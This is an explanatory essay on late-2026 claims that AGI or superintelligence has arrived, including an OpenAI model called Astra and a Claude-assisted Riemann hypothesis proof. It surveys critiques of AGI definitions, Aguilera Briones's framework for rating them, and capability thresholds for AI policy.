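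Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed. The Society's list includes the coffee test and Goertzel's robot student, which both need a robot, and Nilsson's employment test, which would need hundreds of jobs. The Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a different, unreleased model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery means judging OpenAI's whole collection of models, which is not a single system under most definitions of AGI.

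The 2025 definition would allow a more complete assessment, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone who quotes an AGI Score for Astra should therefore say who graded it and how. Astra cannot count as AGI under that definition unless it earns marks for storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero, however well it does on everything else. In the more favourable ARC test, Astra kept its reasoning from one request to the next, but that wouldn't earn those marks because the memory tests cover a much longer period.

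### From AGI to superintelligence

By November, some of the people announcing arrivals had moved on from AGI to superintelligence. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model in the post and gave no specific evidence. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was more cautious and wrote that superintelligence "is arriving".

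Reports differed on the proof's status. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, treated it as settled and reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, people mainly need to check that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

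Even if the proof is correct, Marcus and Brundage's judges would still have to find out how much Alpöge contributed and decide whether a proof in pure mathematics counts as a scientific discovery.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk sarcastically in a post that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes in full. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas companies have billions of hours of driving data and still cannot build a car that drives itself everywhere. Another user replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is Chollet's point about priors, and it is fair, because a learner driver already knows what a pedestrian is and can judge how far away a wall is. But 17 years is only about 150,000 hours, so the teenager still learns from far less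 data than the companies have.

The proof and the driving are compatible under the grid of Morris and colleagues, which rates a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. A model can do mathematics better than any living person and still have a much lower overall rating. Musk's claim and LeCun's reply conflict only if "superintelligence" has to cover both mathematics and driving.

Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he predicted on 1 December that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, a description that is no easier to test than AGI.

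### Values in the definition

Some researchers would go further than Altman and give up the search for a single definition. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors argue that every definition of intelligence has values built into it, because someone has to decide which abilities count. In Aguilera Briones's summary, disputes about AGI reflect real conflicts over which abilities and futures are worth building toward. He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who agree on everything that happens in a film may still disagree about whether it is art, and more facts about the film won't settle the matter, because "art" is partly a word of praise.

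OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a standard like this puts productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. A machine that could replace most office workers but couldn't comfort a frightened child might meet it, because parents aren't paid to comfort their children.

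Such definitions can still be useful. Statisticians who measure inflation also have to decide what a typical household buys, and pensioners and students could reasonably want different baskets of goods. Governments still find the figure useful because the statisticians publish the basket and keep to it. The argument from values is strong against anyone who presents a definition of AGI as a discovery about nature, but weaker against someone who admits it is a choice and explains it.

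### Whether intelligence is general

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, only different abilities that can work against each other. A small child who tries everything learns a lot about the world but is bad at getting out of the house on time. An adult is efficient but may never try the odd possibility that turns out to be right. If a mind cannot be excellent at both exploring and getting things done, it makes little sense to rank minds on one scale.

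LeCun also denies that human intelligence is general, and he has supported this by counting possible tasks. A small version of the argument uses pictures made of 100 cells, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such pictures, or about 10³⁰. A rule that sorts them into two groups must give an answer for every picture, so the number of possible rules is:

2^(2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 2^(10³⁰)

If it takes 10¹⁶ bits to describe a human brain completely, there are at most 2^(10¹⁶) different brains of that size. Even if each of them could apply a different rule, people could apply only a vanishingly small share of the rules, which by this count makes humans extreme specialists.

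The count is correct, but nearly all of these rules sort pictures as randomly as coin tosses would, and nobody would want to learn one. Legg and Hutter avoided this problem by giving more weight to simple environments. Most of the other definitions avoid it by comparing machines with people. "General" then means roughly as broad as a person, and a system can be that broad even if LeCun's count makes it a specialist. He is right that the word implies more than this. "Human-level" would be more accurate if the definition specified which humans.

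Gopnik's argument is a stronger objection to total scores than to profiles, because a profile can show that a system explores well but finishes little, which a total score can't show.

### AGI as a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raises a more practical objection. It argues that AI's effects would not suddenly appear at any level of capability. Businesses need years to reorganize around a new technology, so the economy would change little when AGI first arrived.

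The first atomic explosion, in July 1945, was a milestone in the ordinary sense because witnesses knew at once that it had worked and other governments had to respond. Brockman's announcement forced no such response, and he expected people to identify the date of AGI's arrival only by looking back. He invited users to make up their own minds.

The main counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research. A company that automated its own research might advance faster than the rest of the world could react, without waiting for others to adopt the technology. If so, there may be a threshold after all. But it would concern one kind of work in a few companies, and a forecaster could track it without deciding whether the system also matched people at diplomacy or film criticism.

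### Aguilera Briones's framework

Aguilera Briones offers a procedure, not another definition, for institutions such as ministries and courts that have to decide whether to rely on a definition of AGI. They rate the definition as high, partial or low on five questions. Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed? Does the definition require breadth that a claimant can't narrow after seeing the results? Is it clear whether a system has to act on its own? Is the comparison group precisely defined? Does the definition keep the same meaning over time? He applies the questions to five examples.

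| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outperforms humans at many tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| The 2025 definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

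He deliberately computes no total. This is sensible because the definitions in the last two rows have the same marks but measure quite different things, and could classify the same machine differently. Some of the marks are debatable. He rates the 2025 definition highly for testability because it borrows from a century of human test design, but its graders still have to judge by ear whether a voice sounds natural. He does say that good tests for people may not measure the same abilities in machines.

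The definition that most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived has the worst marks in the table. Someone who claims only that a machine outperforms people at many tasks can choose the tasks after seeing what the machine does well.

A defender of such claims can answer that if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, then requiring humanlike memory or success at contrived puzzles sets the standard so high that no useful machine will meet it. Aguilera Briones thinks this is a legitimate argument, but one for choosing a particular definition, and he wants people to make it openly before they announce a result.

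The second half of his procedure is to ask who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. In the case of Huang's claim in March, Fridman proposed the rule and Huang declared that machines had met it. Huang also relaxed the rule as he answered, from running a company to launching one that soon fails. He had an interest in the verdict because he leads a company that sells chips to AI developers, and there was nobody to appeal to. Aguilera Briones insists that an interest doesn't make a claim false. A safety standard that a firm writes for itself may be a good one, but most people would want somebody else to check it.

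He calls the ability to set, contest and certify such a standard "definitional sovereignty". A country might build its own data centres and keep its citizens' data at home, yet still regulate AI by a foreign company's definition. Having a domestic ministry write the definition wouldn't solve the problem if nobody could challenge the ministry either. A country can safely adopt a foreign standard if it can inspect the standard, help revise it and stop using it.

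### Directions and thresholds

A vague term can still be useful. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines seemed "a nutcase". A loose definition gave scattered researchers a shared name and direction, and a precise one would probably have divided them. Aguilera Briones's marks apply to definitions used to settle disputes. He accepts that a definition meant only to help people coordinate can be vaguer, and that one meant to warn of danger should allow some false alarms.

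Precise thresholds can serve many of the policy purposes for which people want a definition of AGI. A safety rule might apply once a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help in, say, 3 out of 20 trials. An unemployment programme could expand once job losses in a given occupation pass a set number. Officials could check either condition without agreeing on what intelligence is. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations works this way, although it measures computing rather than what a model can do.

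OpenAI's leaders have suggested something similar for superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart such systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Each step would need its own tests. "Smarter than people" is as hard to measure as AGI, but outside examiners could check a system's skill at cyberattacks or at designing experiments.

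Unlike the term AGI, thresholds cover only the abilities that someone thought of in advance, and a general system is likely to have others. A regulator who tests for ten dangerous skills may miss an eleventh, or a danger that comes from combining two harmless ones. Examiners could reduce this risk by also testing every new model on a large, changing set of unfamiliar tasks before its release, without having to decide whether the model is AGI.
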